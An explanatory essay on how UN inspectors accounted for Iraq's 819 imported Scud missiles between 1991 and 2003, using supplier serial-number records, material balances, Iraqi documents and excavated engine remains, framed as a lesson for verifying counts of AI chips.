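# How UN inspectors counted Iraq's Scud missiles by serial number, and what the count offers for AI chips

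## Iraq's Scud missiles and the secret destruction of 1991

By 1988 Iraq had bought 819 Scud-type ballistic missiles from the Soviet Union. It fired most of them in its war with Iran and used others in tests and in the Gulf War of 1991, after which the United Nations ordered it to give up the rest. Iraq presented some for destruction and hid others, which it later said it had secretly blown up. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent years checking this claim, in part by reading serial numbers off wrecked engines. UNSCOM told the Security Council in October 1997 that it could account for 817 of the 819 missiles (*Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission*, 1997). AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, also have serial numbers, and anyone trying to check how many a country holds would face some of the same difficulties.

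### What the Security Council demanded

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. By its own figures, Iraq launched 50 missiles at coalition forces and 43 at Israel during the fighting. One attack, on an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killed 28 military personnel, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation.

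In April 1991 the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, their major parts, and the plants that repaired or produced them. It had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of these items. Inspectors would then check the declaration on site, and they could also visit places that Iraq had not named.

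The Council required Iraq to surrender its chemical and biological weapons to the inspectors, but to destroy its missiles itself while the inspectors watched. The Council therefore wanted the missiles destroyed, and Iraq breached the terms by blowing them up in the desert with no inspectors present. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all the disarmament steps. This gave Iraq a reason to say that all the banned weapons were gone whether or not they were, so its word alone was weak evidence.

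The job of checking fell to UNSCOM, led at first by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. UNMOVIC, which succeeded UNSCOM in 1999, wrote in its *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) that no international system of on-site inspection existed in 1991 for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, and that there was still none for missiles sixteen years later. In an exchange of letters in May 1991, Iraq agreed that inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy records, interview staff, photograph sites from the air, and take samples and send them abroad for analysis. UNSCOM's headquarters began with a dozen officers and experts at most, and even after it expanded in 1992 and 1993 it had only four or five experts for each type of weapon. Governments lent specialists, aircraft and laboratories for the inspections.

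### The missile and its parts

Scud-B is the NATO name for a Soviet missile with a range of about 300 kilometres. From 1987 Iraq converted more than half of its imported stock into the Al Hussein, which could reach about 650 kilometres. Both missiles far exceeded the Council's range limit.

The engine of such a missile burns a liquid fuel with a liquid oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen. A turbopump, a pump driven by a turbine, forces the two liquids from their tanks into a combustion chamber. The hot gas escapes through the nozzle and pushes the missile forward. The airframe is the missile's body, which UNMOVIC notes is normally 880 millimetres across in a Scud. It contains the tanks and a compartment for instruments, including the gyroscopes that help keep the missile on course. The warhead, at the front, is filled with high explosive or, in what UNSCOM called a special warhead, with a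 chemical or biological agent. The launcher can be a fixed stand or a heavy vehicle with an arm that raises the missile upright.

These parts are not equally useful to an inspector. The main fuel, TM-185, and the oxidizer, AK-27I, were used only in Scud-type missiles in Iraq, so a hidden stock of either would have pointed to hidden missiles, but liquids cannot carry serial numbers. A third propellant, the starting fuel, was also used in permitted missiles, and UNSCOM left it out of its accounts. Iraq had learned to make its own warheads and launchers, and it could combine them with imported missiles almost at will, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), the long accounting that the Dutch and Slovenian ambassadors passed to the Council. A surviving warhead therefore does not show which missile it flew on or would have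 flown on.

The engine is more helpful because each missile has one, and the supplier had a record of the engines' serial numbers. The engine could serve as an identity-bearing part, a component whose number identifies the whole item.

### The declared 48 and the hidden 85

According to figures Iraq gave later, it had 133 operational imported missiles left when its declaration fell due in April 1991. It declared 48 and kept back 85, or 64 per cent of the total. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the 48 in early July, along with 14 conventional warheads and six mobile launchers, according to its *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

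The secret destruction, which UN documents call unilateral, began at almost the same time. Iraq first said it had all taken place in the summer of 1991. In its final account, Iraq said it had destroyed the missiles in mid-July and October, and some of the dates it gave for warheads and launchers proved false. According to an UNSCOM briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), at least three missiles survived the summer. Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the wreckage, much of it in the Nibai desert north of Baghdad. They melted down some other items.

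Iraq may have destroyed the missiles in secret, though the UN would gladly have watched it do so openly, because handing over 85 more in July would have exposed its April declaration as false. Iraq said it secretly destroyed the components of its home-made missiles to conceal what it had acquired or manufactured and how far the programme had got. UNSCOM's account of this appears in another briefing, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008).

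UNSCOM knew nothing of the 85 at the time. The Council found Iraq's first declarations inadequate, however, and in resolution 707 of August 1991 it demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of the weapons programmes, a formal declaration covering past work as well as present stocks. By the end of the year the inspectors had disposed of the missile weapons that Iraq had declared after the ceasefire, and had concluded that there must be more. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had withheld 85 missiles, more than 130 warheads and eight mobile launchers, and said that none of them still existed.

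This claim was hard to check because Iraq had lied about having the missiles, and the evidence was scrap metal buried at sites that Iraq itself pointed out. Even after its admission, Iraq planted pieces of destroyed weapons at some sites and moved or removed pieces at others, according to the first of the two Center for Nonproliferation Studies texts. In March 1993 Ekéus said that his inspectors could not account for 200 of Iraq's roughly 800 Scuds, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' survey of the programme. That is well over twice the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed, so the doubt must also have extended to missiles that Iraq said it had fired or tested.

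### The defection of Hussein Kamel

In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, left the country. UNSCOM soon received a large cache of documents on the banned programmes, which had been at a chicken farm he owned.

The papers undermined UNSCOM's own findings as well as Iraq's declarations. Inspectors had to revise several favourable conclusions they had reported to the Council because, as UNSCOM later admitted, those conclusions had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. Iraq now acknowledged that it had put biological agents into weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also admitted that it had produced missile engines without cannibalising Soviet ones and had misrepresented the number and purpose of its missile tests. Because a test flight uses up a missile, a false test record also falsifies the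 account of where the missiles went.

UNSCOM began to put more weight on evidence it could check itself, whether paper or metal, and set out to verify the secret destruction thoroughly. It also searched for more documents, because it judged that the cache held only selected categories of documents and that Iraq had kept the rest.

Iraq had filed a first full disclosure of its missile programme in May 1992, and now had to write another. The November 1995 version ran to more than 2,500 pages, and Iraq described it as final, but UNSCOM did not accept it as full or complete. Iraq produced a draft with significant new information in February 1996, another draft in May, and an official version in June or July (UNSCOM's own reports disagree on the month). The inspectors went on to test this official version, together with Iraq's many later clarifications.

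Relations were poor throughout. In early June 1996 Iraq kept an inspection team out of several sites, citing national security, and the Council passed another resolution insisting on access. The two sides still agreed on a joint programme of action on 22 June. Its top priority was the material balance of the banned weapons and their major components. The lower priorities were the secret destruction, the search for documents, and how certain individuals had kept banned items until August 1995.

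### The material balance

A material balance is an account in which everything acquired must equal everything used, destroyed or still held:

**acquired = used + destroyed + held**

Suppose a waterworks bought 50 numbered pumps, and its manager tells an auditor that none are left. The repair book lists 30 that wore out in service, and a scrap dealer's receipts cover another 18. This leaves a residual of two pumps that are unaccounted for, meaning that no evidence shows what became of them. The auditor cannot tell from subtraction alone whether the two pumps are in somebody's shed, the repair book missed two breakdowns, or the supplier delivered 48 pumps and billed for 50.

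Serial numbers let an auditor catch errors that cancel out in the totals. If the repair book lists one worn-out pump twice, the total can come out right even though another pump is still in the shed. An auditor who has the serial numbers will see the repeated entry and know which pump to look for.

The last term of the equation was supposed to be zero, because Iraq said that it held no banned missiles. The evidence of use and destruction therefore had to add up to everything Iraq had acquired. UNSCOM called this approach the cornerstone of its verification effort and maintained that Iraq alone was responsible for supplying the evidence on both sides. UNSCOM also acknowledged that the opening total in many of its balances was Iraq's own declaration, which it had not always been able to verify. It declined to draw up a balance for biological weapons because neither side of the equation had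 a firm basis. The imported missiles were a better case because the supplier could say what it had delivered.

### A destruction without records

The balance also needed evidence of destruction, and Iraq said it had kept no such evidence for the 85 missiles. In a letter to the Security Council dated 17 November 1997, Iraq wrote that the destruction was "carried out entirely unrecorded". It said it had made no written or visual record because it had not foreseen that it would have to prove the destruction to anybody.

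This is a weak excuse, because the Council had required supervised destruction in April 1991, three months before the first secret explosions, and UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of the 48 declared missiles earlier that July. It is easier to believe as a description of what happened. If the purpose was to prevent anyone from learning that Iraq had kept the missiles back, a careful record would have endangered the people who made it.

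The word "entirely" is still too strong. In late 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed in secret, which covered the 85 imported missiles and mentioned seven more made in Iraq. UNSCOM reported in 1997 that Iraq had also supplied lists of destroyed engine components in November 1995. In October 1996 UNSCOM recorded a milder Iraqi position, that the destruction operations had not been *fully* documented.

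These statements can be partly reconciled. A list of missiles differs from a record of their destruction, such as a dated certificate or a film, and someone may draw up a list years after the event. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, found signs that something like this had happened. Iraqi officials had reportedly interviewed more than 100 soldiers and others who saw, or claimed to have seen, what became of the missiles. The officials appear to have assembled the declaration of secret destruction that went to the UN from these recollections, without matching serial numbers. The team considered the method prone to error.

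Iraq's inventory was based on memory, so it was poor proof that anything had been destroyed. But it committed Iraq to a figure that inspectors could test by digging up the engines.

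## Establishing that 819 missiles had been delivered

UNSCOM could use the buried engines to test Iraq's claim about the 85 missiles only if it also knew how many missiles Iraq had bought. A state can hide missiles without forging any record of their use or destruction if it can get inspectors to accept an opening total that is too low. By Iraq's final account, it had fired, tested or otherwise disposed of 686 imported missiles before the ceasefire, and it then destroyed 48 in front of UN inspectors. If Iraq had declared only 734 imports, the totals would have matched exactly with the 85 hidden missiles left out.

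According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Iraq declared 819 imported Scud-Bs in August 1991, seven months before it admitted to hiding any. It also declared 819 imported conventional warheads, 818 tonnes of main fuel and 2,895 tonnes of oxidizer. That is about one tonne of fuel and three and a half tonnes of oxidizer for each missile.

Iraq was therefore more honest about its imports than about its remaining missiles. By declaring that it had imported 819 and had only 48 left, it implied that it had used up 771, which is 85 more than it later claimed. It told a similar lie about its mobile launchers. According to UNSCOM, Iraq maintained until March 1992 that several had been destroyed in the war with Iran, then admitted that they had survived until 1991.

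### The supplier's records

The supplier gave the inspectors its delivery data and the serial numbers of the engines and other components. UNSCOM called this information essential to the missile balance.

A list from someone other than the inspected state makes it harder for that state to lie about the opening total. To remove 50 missiles from the account, Iraq would have needed the supplier to leave out the same 50 serial numbers. The supplier had presumably drawn up its records when it shipped the missiles, years before anyone had a reason to care how many Iraq would declare. Iraq also could not be sure how much the supplier had told the inspectors, so even a small understatement was risky.

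The supplier could still have made mistakes or withheld information. Governments did not always help UNSCOM, which in January 1999 was still waiting for several of them to answer its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases. But inspectors compared the supplier's serial numbers with those on the excavated wreckage, which helped them account for 817 missiles, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). An invented list is very unlikely to have matched engines that Iraq had buried in the desert. A match shows that a listed missile existed, but not that the list was complete.

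The count was also easier because the missiles apparently came from only one seller. UNMOVIC (2005) established that Iraq's military and industrial build-up drew on more than 200 foreign suppliers between the mid-1970s and 1990, and an inspector adding up purchases from dozens of companies needs accurate records from each. The missiles' supplier also confirmed how many launchers it had sold. No seller could confirm what Iraq had made itself, such as the 121 warheads it said it had built or begun to build.

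The engine numbers were especially useful because Iraq took so many of the missiles apart. The Al Hussein carried more propellant than the Scud-B, and Iraq built it by cannibalising other Scuds. UNMOVIC found that each Al Hussein at first used up two or three of them, and that tests during development consumed more than 50 others. To keep the work going, Iraq bought another 378 missiles from 1986 to 1988. A count of finished missiles alone would have missed those that Iraq had cut up for parts. But engineers can modify a missile's body without changing its engine, so inspectors could still use the engine's number to trace it to a delivery.

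### The question of a second supplier

The supplier could list only the missiles it had sold. If Iraq had also bought Scuds elsewhere, the opening total would be too low, and Iraq could account for every missile on the list while keeping the others.

UNSCOM received numerous reports of such purchases but found no evidence for them. According to *Scud*, a Federation of American Scientists page that cites UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), UNSCOM judged that no other country had supplied any missiles. In January 1999 UNSCOM was more cautious, and wrote only that it did not have evidence to confirm the reports. It may have softened its wording partly because Hussein Kamel's defection, four months after the 1995 report, gave it reason to distrust its earlier favourable conclusions.

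Finding no evidence of a purchase does not prove that there was none, but it is stronger evidence if a purchase would have left many traces. A second stock of Scuds would have needed propellant, launchers and trained crews, and somebody would probably have kept a contract or shipping papers, or talked about it later. UNSCOM found no evidence of a second source for the launchers either. However, a few extra missiles would have left fewer traces than a few hundred, because Iraq could have fired them from launchers it already had.

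The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq did look for missiles in other countries, although none of the following cases involved a delivery of Scuds. During its war with Iran, Iraq tried and failed to buy a missile abroad that could reach Tehran, according to UNMOVIC. In 1984 it contracted a foreign supplier to develop a different missile, the BADR-2000, but by its own account it had received no complete missiles by the end of 1988. In 1995 a foreign middleman offered Iraq five dismantled second-hand launchers, much larger than those for Scuds, and some of the parts had already reached a neighbouring country. Iraq said it had turned the offer down, but UNMOVIC noted that it had supplied no evidence.

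### The Iraqi list of serial numbers

The Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question*, an annex to its main report, reproduces Iraqi data that the group recovered after the 2003 invasion. The data includes a serial number for each of the 819 missiles and records what became of all but three disputed ones. The group thought Iraq had most likely prepared the data for technical meetings in early 1998, but Iraq reportedly never gave it to the UN.

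The papers come from Iraq rather than the supplier, so they cannot replace the outside check. They also cannot settle whether there was a second supplier. According to their titles, the summary charts that came with the list cover rockets "provided by Russia", so missiles from anywhere else would not have belonged in them.

The list arranges the missiles by year of delivery:

| Year | Missiles | First serial number | Last serial number |
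|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 45 | 742504 | 742699 |
| 1978 | 42 | 784018 | 784180 |
| 1979 | 28 | 794532 | 794636 |
| 1982 | 30 | 827615 | 827708 |
| 1983 | 45 | 838648 | 839073 |
| 1984 | 135 | 841101 | 841998 |
| 1985 | 116 | 853203 | 853689 |
| 1986 | 185 | 863692 | 866698 |
| 1987 | 193 | 876704 | 878891 |
| **Total** | **819** | | |

More than three quarters of the missiles arrived in the last four of these years. The yearly figures also agree with UNMOVIC's count of 441 missiles before 1986 and 378 from 1986 to 1988. This is reassuring, although UNMOVIC may have known of the list, which the Iraq Survey Group had printed before UNMOVIC published its figures.

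The dates agree less well. The annex's introduction puts the deliveries between 1972 and 1988, but the list runs from 1974 to 1987. The 1972 date may come from the first Scud contract, which UNMOVIC says Iraq signed that year, two years before deliveries began. The 1988 date is harder to explain, but perhaps the last missiles left the factory in 1987 and reached Iraq in 1988, and whoever compiled the list took the year from the serial number.

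The first two digits of a serial number match the year on the list, so 742504 appears under 1974. The other four look like a running count. They rise from 2504 in 1974 to 9073 in 1983. In 1984 they drop to 1101, as a four-digit counter would after passing 9999, and they reach 8891 in 1987. The last number for 1985 ends in 3689 and the first for 1986 ends in 3692, so the count does not restart each January.

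The serial numbers on the list have many gaps. The sequence from the first missile of 1974 to the last covers 196 possible numbers, but only 45 are on the list and 151 are missing. The factory probably numbered all its output in one series and sent the rest to the Soviet forces or to other customers, although this is a guess from the pattern. Whatever the reason for the gaps, a missing number is little evidence of a hidden missile unless the seller can confirm that it sent that missile to Iraq.

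The annex also seems to contain copying errors. One missile listed under 1984 has the number 831347, with the prefix for 1983. It comes between 841342 and 841354, and the last four digits of every number under 1983 are 8648 or higher, so the correct number is almost certainly 841347. Elsewhere, an engine number has only five digits, 85366. Such errors would not affect the total, but when inspectors match individual serial numbers, one wrong digit can create two false discrepancies, with a missile on the delivery list that can't be found and an engine that is found but isn't on the list.

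### What serial numbers add to a count

The Iraq Survey Group may have published a real case of double counting, without remarking on it. In March 2003 UNMOVIC oversaw the destruction of 72 Al Samud II missiles, a shorter-range type that Iraq had built itself. The Survey Group printed a table of what it described as the serial numbers of 62 of them. The table has 62 entries, but 020236 appears under both 3 March and 12 March, which leaves 61 different numbers. Somebody either miscopied a number or counted one missile twice.

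A list of serial numbers also makes substitution harder. If Iraq had kept a working imported missile and blown up a home-made engine in its place, or buried the remains of an engine it had already fired, the count of wrecks would still have been correct. But an inspector with the supplier's list could have found that the serial number on the wreck belonged to no imported missile, or to one that Iraq had already reported as fired. The list identifies only the numbered part, however. If Iraqi engineers had moved an engine to another missile before destroying the engine, the rest of the original missile could have survived. They did sometimes exchange engines, and one exchange before a test flight in December 1990 confused the record of a disputed missile.

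A serial number that is not on the list also needs an explanation. Iraq could have made the engine itself or got it from an unknown supplier, or somebody could have misread the number on damaged metal. A misreading probably explains one nozzle whose possible numbers matched no missile that Iraq had received.

Dated delivery records can show that a declared use could not have taken place. Iraq declared that it had received 35 turbopumps from a foreign supplier for the engines it was trying to build, and had used 14 of them in tests. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM obtained documents proving that two of the pumps had reached Iraq six months after Iraq said it had used them.

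Inspectors could also have used the Scud list to predict which serial numbers they would find in the desert. By Iraq's account, every missile delivered before 1985 was gone by the Gulf War. The missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 or destroyed afterwards all have numbers beginning with 85, 86 or 87. An engine from 1974 among the remains of the 85 destroyed missiles would have contradicted this account, even though the engine was a genuine import.

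For the Al Samud II, by contrast, the Iraq Survey Group had no list of every missile Iraq had built, so it had to estimate how many there were. It took Iraq's target of ten missiles a month, assumed the factory had met it for 13 months, and added reports of about 24 more. It gave the total as 150, although its figures add up to 154. That difference of four missiles is twice the number that UNSCOM could not account for among the 819 Scuds.

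## Accounting for the 686 missiles fired, tested or used in training

Having accepted 819 as the opening total, UNSCOM had to establish what had become of each missile. Iraq's declarations divided them into six groups, which UNSCOM listed in January 1999 with the evidence it had for each:

| What Iraq said happened | Missiles | UNSCOM's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
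| Used in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent sources for some firings, especially in early 1988 |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent sources for a number of test firings |
| Fired in the Gulf War, January–March 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent sources for nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched the destruction |
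| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remains from 83 missiles |

The first four rows add up to 686 of the 817 missiles in the final account, or 84 per cent. UNSCOM relied mainly on Iraqi documents for these. Its inspectors watched the destruction of only 48 missiles and identified engine remains from 83 more, so their own observations cover 131 missiles, or 16 per cent. In November 1997 the commission's members described the 817 as "effectively accounted for", which does not mean that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 817.

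### Why past use is hard to check

When a missile is fired, its engine, which bears a serial number, lands with it. Iraq said it had used 609 of the 686 missiles in two wars, mostly against Iran, and UNSCOM had no right of access outside Iraq. Any debris from the early 1980s had probably been scrapped long before the inspections. To check a launch from 1984, inspectors had little evidence beyond the Iraqi army's own files.

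It would therefore have been easier for Iraq to hide a surviving missile by claiming to have fired it, which only meant adding one launch to a month of heavy fighting, than by claiming to have destroyed it, which would have required a plausible wreck. Subtracting the 686 from 819 leaves 133 missiles at the ceasefire. Each false launch lowers that figure by one, so inspectors would not look for the hidden missile.

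In mid-1996 a general who had defected from Iraq said he believed that Saddam Hussein had kept some 40 Scud-type missiles, according to the US Department of Defense. Iraq could have hidden that many by overstating its past use by only about 6 per cent.

Iraq had already given a false account of past losses for its mobile launchers, and the discrepancy over chemical bombs was much bigger. In July 1998 UNSCOM inspectors found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared. Iraq took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it, even after the Security Council demanded it back.

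The document's figures could have been wrong or incomplete, so it does not prove that 6,000 bombs survived. But UNSCOM concluded that it no longer had a valid starting point for calculating how many chemical weapons Iraq had left in 1991. The inspectors found the document eight months after the commission endorsed the missile count, which also depended heavily on Iraqi records of what the army had used in the 1980s.

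Propellant might have offered a separate check, since every launch uses some. However, Iraq supplied no documents for its propellant imports, and UNSCOM calculated consumption from what the launches and engine tests would have required. If Iraq had invented a launch, that calculation would have included propellant for it.

### The war with Iran

The 516 missiles in this row make up 63 per cent of all the imports, so a small percentage error here would matter more than a large one elsewhere. UNSCOM said that independent sources corroborated some of the firings, particularly those in the "War of the Cities" of February to April 1988, when Iraq and Iran fired missiles at each other's cities. It did not name the sources, which may have included people in the cities under attack and governments whose satellites could detect a launch.

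A table in the Iraq Survey Group's annex indicates what kind of documents supported the figure. It comes from a December 1997 account by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the agency that dealt with the inspectors. The table tracks imported warheads rather than missiles, but its total for the war is also 516. The directorate cited 33 documents for these warheads, and one of them, dated 19 May 1988, covers 189 warheads. That document must include most or all of the launches in the War of the Cities.

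The busiest period of firing therefore also had the best outside evidence. Even if independent sources had confirmed all 189 of those launches, the accounting for another 327 from 1980 to 1987 would have depended mostly on Iraqi documents. Those 327 were 40 per cent of all the missiles Iraq imported.

The early papers are also the least detailed. Two from November 1980 cover 69 warheads without identifying any by number. Another, from March 1981, concerns a failed launch, and the directorate noted that the item would be used for reverse-engineering. So at least one item that Iraq listed as fired at Iran never reached Iran, and a "used" item could still exist. The listing was probably innocent, since an army would also remove a failed weapon from its stock records when giving it to engineers.

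There are also reasons to trust the papers. If they are genuine, the army wrote them years before anyone asked Iraq to account for its missiles, because it needed to know how many it had left. A forger working in the 1990s would have had to fit each false paper into a series of others.

The papers are also consistent with the delivery years on the Iraqi list of serial numbers. Iraq could not have fired missiles it had not yet received. By the end of 1981 it had received 115, and the papers show 90 fired, used in training or sent back, so Iraq could have exaggerated its firings up to then by at most 25. This check becomes much weaker as deliveries speed up. By the end of 1985 Iraq had received 441 missiles and had used or returned about 300, so it could have invented well over a hundred launches without contradicting the delivery dates.

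An outside witness, such as someone in Tehran, could confirm that a missile had landed on a particular day, but probably not which missile it was. UNSCOM could use such reports to check the number of launches, but it still had to get the serial numbers of the launched missiles from Iraq.

### The Gulf War

UNSCOM had its best outside evidence for the 93 missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. The target countries were watching closely for launches, and independent sources corroborated nearly all of the firings.

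This was fortunate, because Iraq's own papers are less convincing for the Gulf War than for the 1980s. The monitoring directorate cited two documents for the warheads fired in the war, both dated 8 June 1991, and neither contained the warheads' serial numbers. By then Iraq had already submitted its false declaration to the UN and was hiding 85 missiles. Whoever wrote the documents may have known that inspectors would want to see them, unlike an officer reporting launches in 1984.

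UNSCOM reported that Iraq's data differed from other sources on a small number of launches. Such differences could have innocent causes. A missile that broke up soon after launch and fell inside Iraq might have gone unnoticed abroad, while the Iraqi crew would have recorded it as fired. Observers can also count one missile twice if it breaks into pieces on the way down, as the modified Scuds tended to do.

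Even a small disagreement over the 93 launches matters, because UNSCOM's final count left only two missiles unaccounted for. If Iraq had invented three of the launches, that number would have been five. UNSCOM nevertheless counted all 93 missiles as accounted for.

### Training and tests

The eight missiles in the row for the years before 1980 include two that Iraq returned to the supplier rather than used. On the Iraqi list that the Iraq Survey Group recovered, six are labeled "training" and two "returned". The monitoring directorate's papers also list six warheads used in October 1977 and two sent back to the supplier in April 1980. The two returned missiles should have been among the easiest to verify, because the supplier could say whether it had received them.

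The 69 missiles used in tests are harder to account for. Iraq tested them on its own territory, so no target country could report an impact, and Iraq later admitted that it had misrepresented the tests for years. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' text of an UNSCOM briefing, Iraq had falsified its declarations about testing home-made engines to conceal how far it had got in making its own missiles.

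Those lies could also have distorted the count of imported missiles. In 1995 Iraq disclosed that it had flown four missiles with home-made engines, all in 1990. If Iraq had recorded one of those flights as the test of an imported missile, that missile would have been counted as used while its engine was still in a workshop. There is no evidence that Iraq did this, but inspectors could not have ruled it out by counting test flights. They would have needed to know which engine was in each missile.

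Iraq's own attempt to match missiles to serial numbers also suggests that the test figure is weak. The recovered list has 65 missiles used in tests instead of 69, 86 destroyed in secret instead of 85, and three whose fate was in dispute. The totals for the two wars match those Iraq gave the UN, but this is only mildly reassuring, because someone who already knew the totals could have assigned serial numbers to fit them.

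Seven of the 65 entries are engine tests rather than tests of a missile under development. An engine tested by itself is usually run on a test stand. If these engines were tested that way, they stayed on the ground and could have been available for inspection afterwards. The label "used in a test" does not show whether anybody later destroyed them.

### The analyses of December 1996

Rolf Ekéus took these problems to Baghdad on 8 December 1996, for four days of talks with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. The two men had agreed that UNSCOM would now present its detailed technical findings directly to Iraq's political leaders. UNSCOM hoped this would break the deadlock between the experts, and started with missiles.

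UNSCOM's experts had analysed Iraq's information in several ways, and they showed Aziz that none of the analyses fully accounted for the missiles known to have existed at the end of the Gulf War, according to UNSCOM's April 1997 report. Aziz acknowledged that Iraq could do more on some issues to support its claim that no banned missiles remained.

UNSCOM had shown that Iraq's evidence did not yet support Iraq's conclusion, however the experts combined it. This did not mean that Iraq was hiding missiles, since a mistake in an old test record would have upset the balance just as a hidden missile would.

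The two sides made some progress when Ekéus returned from 20 to 23 February 1997. Iraq supplied further clarifications, and both sides cross-checked serial numbers and other data to make sure they were working from the same premises. This kind of check can find errors that comparing totals would miss. For example, both sides might agree that Iraq had used 69 missiles in tests but be counting different missiles, and one of those missiles might also be on the list of those destroyed in secret.

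UNSCOM learned little in February about why Iraq had concealed missiles after the war or how it had destroyed them. But Iraq agreed to let UNSCOM take missile remains abroad for analysis, which it had refused to do in December. By October UNSCOM could account for all but two of the missiles.

Wreckage alone cannot explain the improvement in UNSCOM's accounting since the early years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 200 missiles were still unaccounted for in March 1993. At most 85 of these can have been missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, so UNSCOM must have settled the other 115 or more with evidence that Iraq had fired or tested them. UNSCOM noted in October 1997 that most of its accounting came from Iraqi documents.

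### The 14 target missiles

When UNMOVIC took over the inspections, it reviewed the same evidence and was less satisfied. In March 2003 it wrote that it could not independently verify the use of some of the missiles that UNSCOM had counted. Its example was 14 Scud-Bs that Iraq said it had used as targets in a project to develop a way to intercept missiles.

These 14 are presumably among the 69 missiles used in tests, since UNSCOM's heading for that row also covered "other experimental activities". They would make up a fifth of the 69. If Iraq had kept all 14, the residual would have been 16 missiles instead of two.

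Iraq had some documents to support its account, in a collection inspectors called the Scud files. But UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have spent valuable operational missiles on such a project, and found that the available data could corroborate only a very small number of the launches Iraq had declared for that time. It concluded that Iraq might have kept some of the missiles.

The argument about motive is not very strong. Iraq had used up dozens of imported missiles in developing the Al Hussein, so it was willing to sacrifice them for research. But it does not seem to have been using up old missiles, because only two of the 65 test missiles on the recovered Iraqi list were delivered before 1985. The list does not, however, identify which ones served as targets.

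The lack of technical records is more troubling. Engineers testing an interceptor need to know where both missiles were and how close they came, so real trials should have produced measurements. UNMOVIC asked Iraq for videotapes and tracking data. Such records would have been much harder to invent than a line in a stock book, and specialists could have checked whether a Scud could fly the recorded path.

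Iraq sent UNMOVIC more information about the project on 8 February 2003. UNMOVIC found nothing significantly new in it and said it did not resolve the outstanding questions. The technical records remained on UNMOVIC's list of things Iraq should hand over. Iraq may no longer have had them, as it said it had destroyed most of the documents on its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC had no evidence that any of the 14 missiles still existed.

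UNMOVIC also proposed a way to check the total without proving every launch. It asked for two reports that the commander of Iraq's missile force had written in 1991, one on 30 January and one in May. Iraq's declarations and outside information both indicated that the reports existed. The January report was written before the fighting ended, so inspectors would have had to subtract the missiles fired after it. The May report could have been more useful, because Iraq had stopped firing missiles by then and had not yet begun to destroy them. If the commander had given the size of his stock, inspectors could have compared it directly with the 133 missiles that Iraq should have had left by its own account.

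## Excavating and identifying the engines, 1992 to 1997

UNSCOM had to rely on Iraqi papers for most of the missiles that Iraq fired in the 1980s. But the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had blown up in secret should have left wreckage, and inspectors had the right to dig for it. On 4 November 1996 Ekeus wrote to Iraq to ask for specific documents on the secret destruction. His inspectors started excavating two days later. Iraq had still not answered the letter when UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1997.

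### From a burial site to a serial number

Iraq told the inspectors where it had blown up the missiles and buried the remains. The inspectors surveyed the ground, dug, and sorted what they found, looking for engine parts with legible serial numbers. They compared each number with the supplier's delivery list. Laboratories abroad then examined the engines to check whether they were the ones listed under those numbers.

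In October 1997 UNSCOM called the part it had used "a key numbered component of an engine". The part may have been the nozzle or the combustion chamber, since the Iraq Survey Group's annex mentions a nozzle with a partly legible number.

Once inspectors knew roughly where to look, they could narrow down a location without Iraq's help. In November 1996, the team that excavated the engines also surveyed a villa with geophysical instruments that detect buried objects. The owner belonged to the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the regime, and in the summer of 1991 he and other officers had taken in several truckloads of banned missile equipment. Iraq admitted this but was evasive about the details. According to UNSCOM, the survey showed exactly where the equipment had lain, and a dig there turned up some remnants. The team could not have surveyed every garden in Baghdad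 this way, so it still needed someone to name the villa.

The engine was the best part to look for because for years it seemed to be the only major part Iraq could not replace. Inspectors knew that Iraq was making airframes, but until 1995 they thought all its engines had come from the Soviet Union, as the journalist Allan George reported that year. If that had been true, every destroyed engine would have meant one missile fewer, whatever Iraq did with the other parts.

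Airframes were much less informative. In January 1999 UNSCOM wrote that it had become practically impossible to draw up a balance for them, because Iraq had so many ways of getting them and had disposed of them so destructively. UNSCOM was discussing missiles made in Iraq, but the imported ones posed the same problem, since the body of an Al Hussein could contain metal from several Scuds.

Explosives break thin-walled tanks into scraps that nobody can assign to a particular missile. Engine parts are heavier and more likely to survive with a readable serial number. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, inspectors eventually recovered thousands of pieces of the imported missiles. Counting those pieces would have been a poor way to estimate the number of missiles.

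The inspectors were also lucky that Iraq had not melted down the imported Soviet engines when it destroyed them, because melting would have left no serial numbers to read. Iraq said it had melted down many of the parts it had collected for home-made engines.

### The debris in 1992

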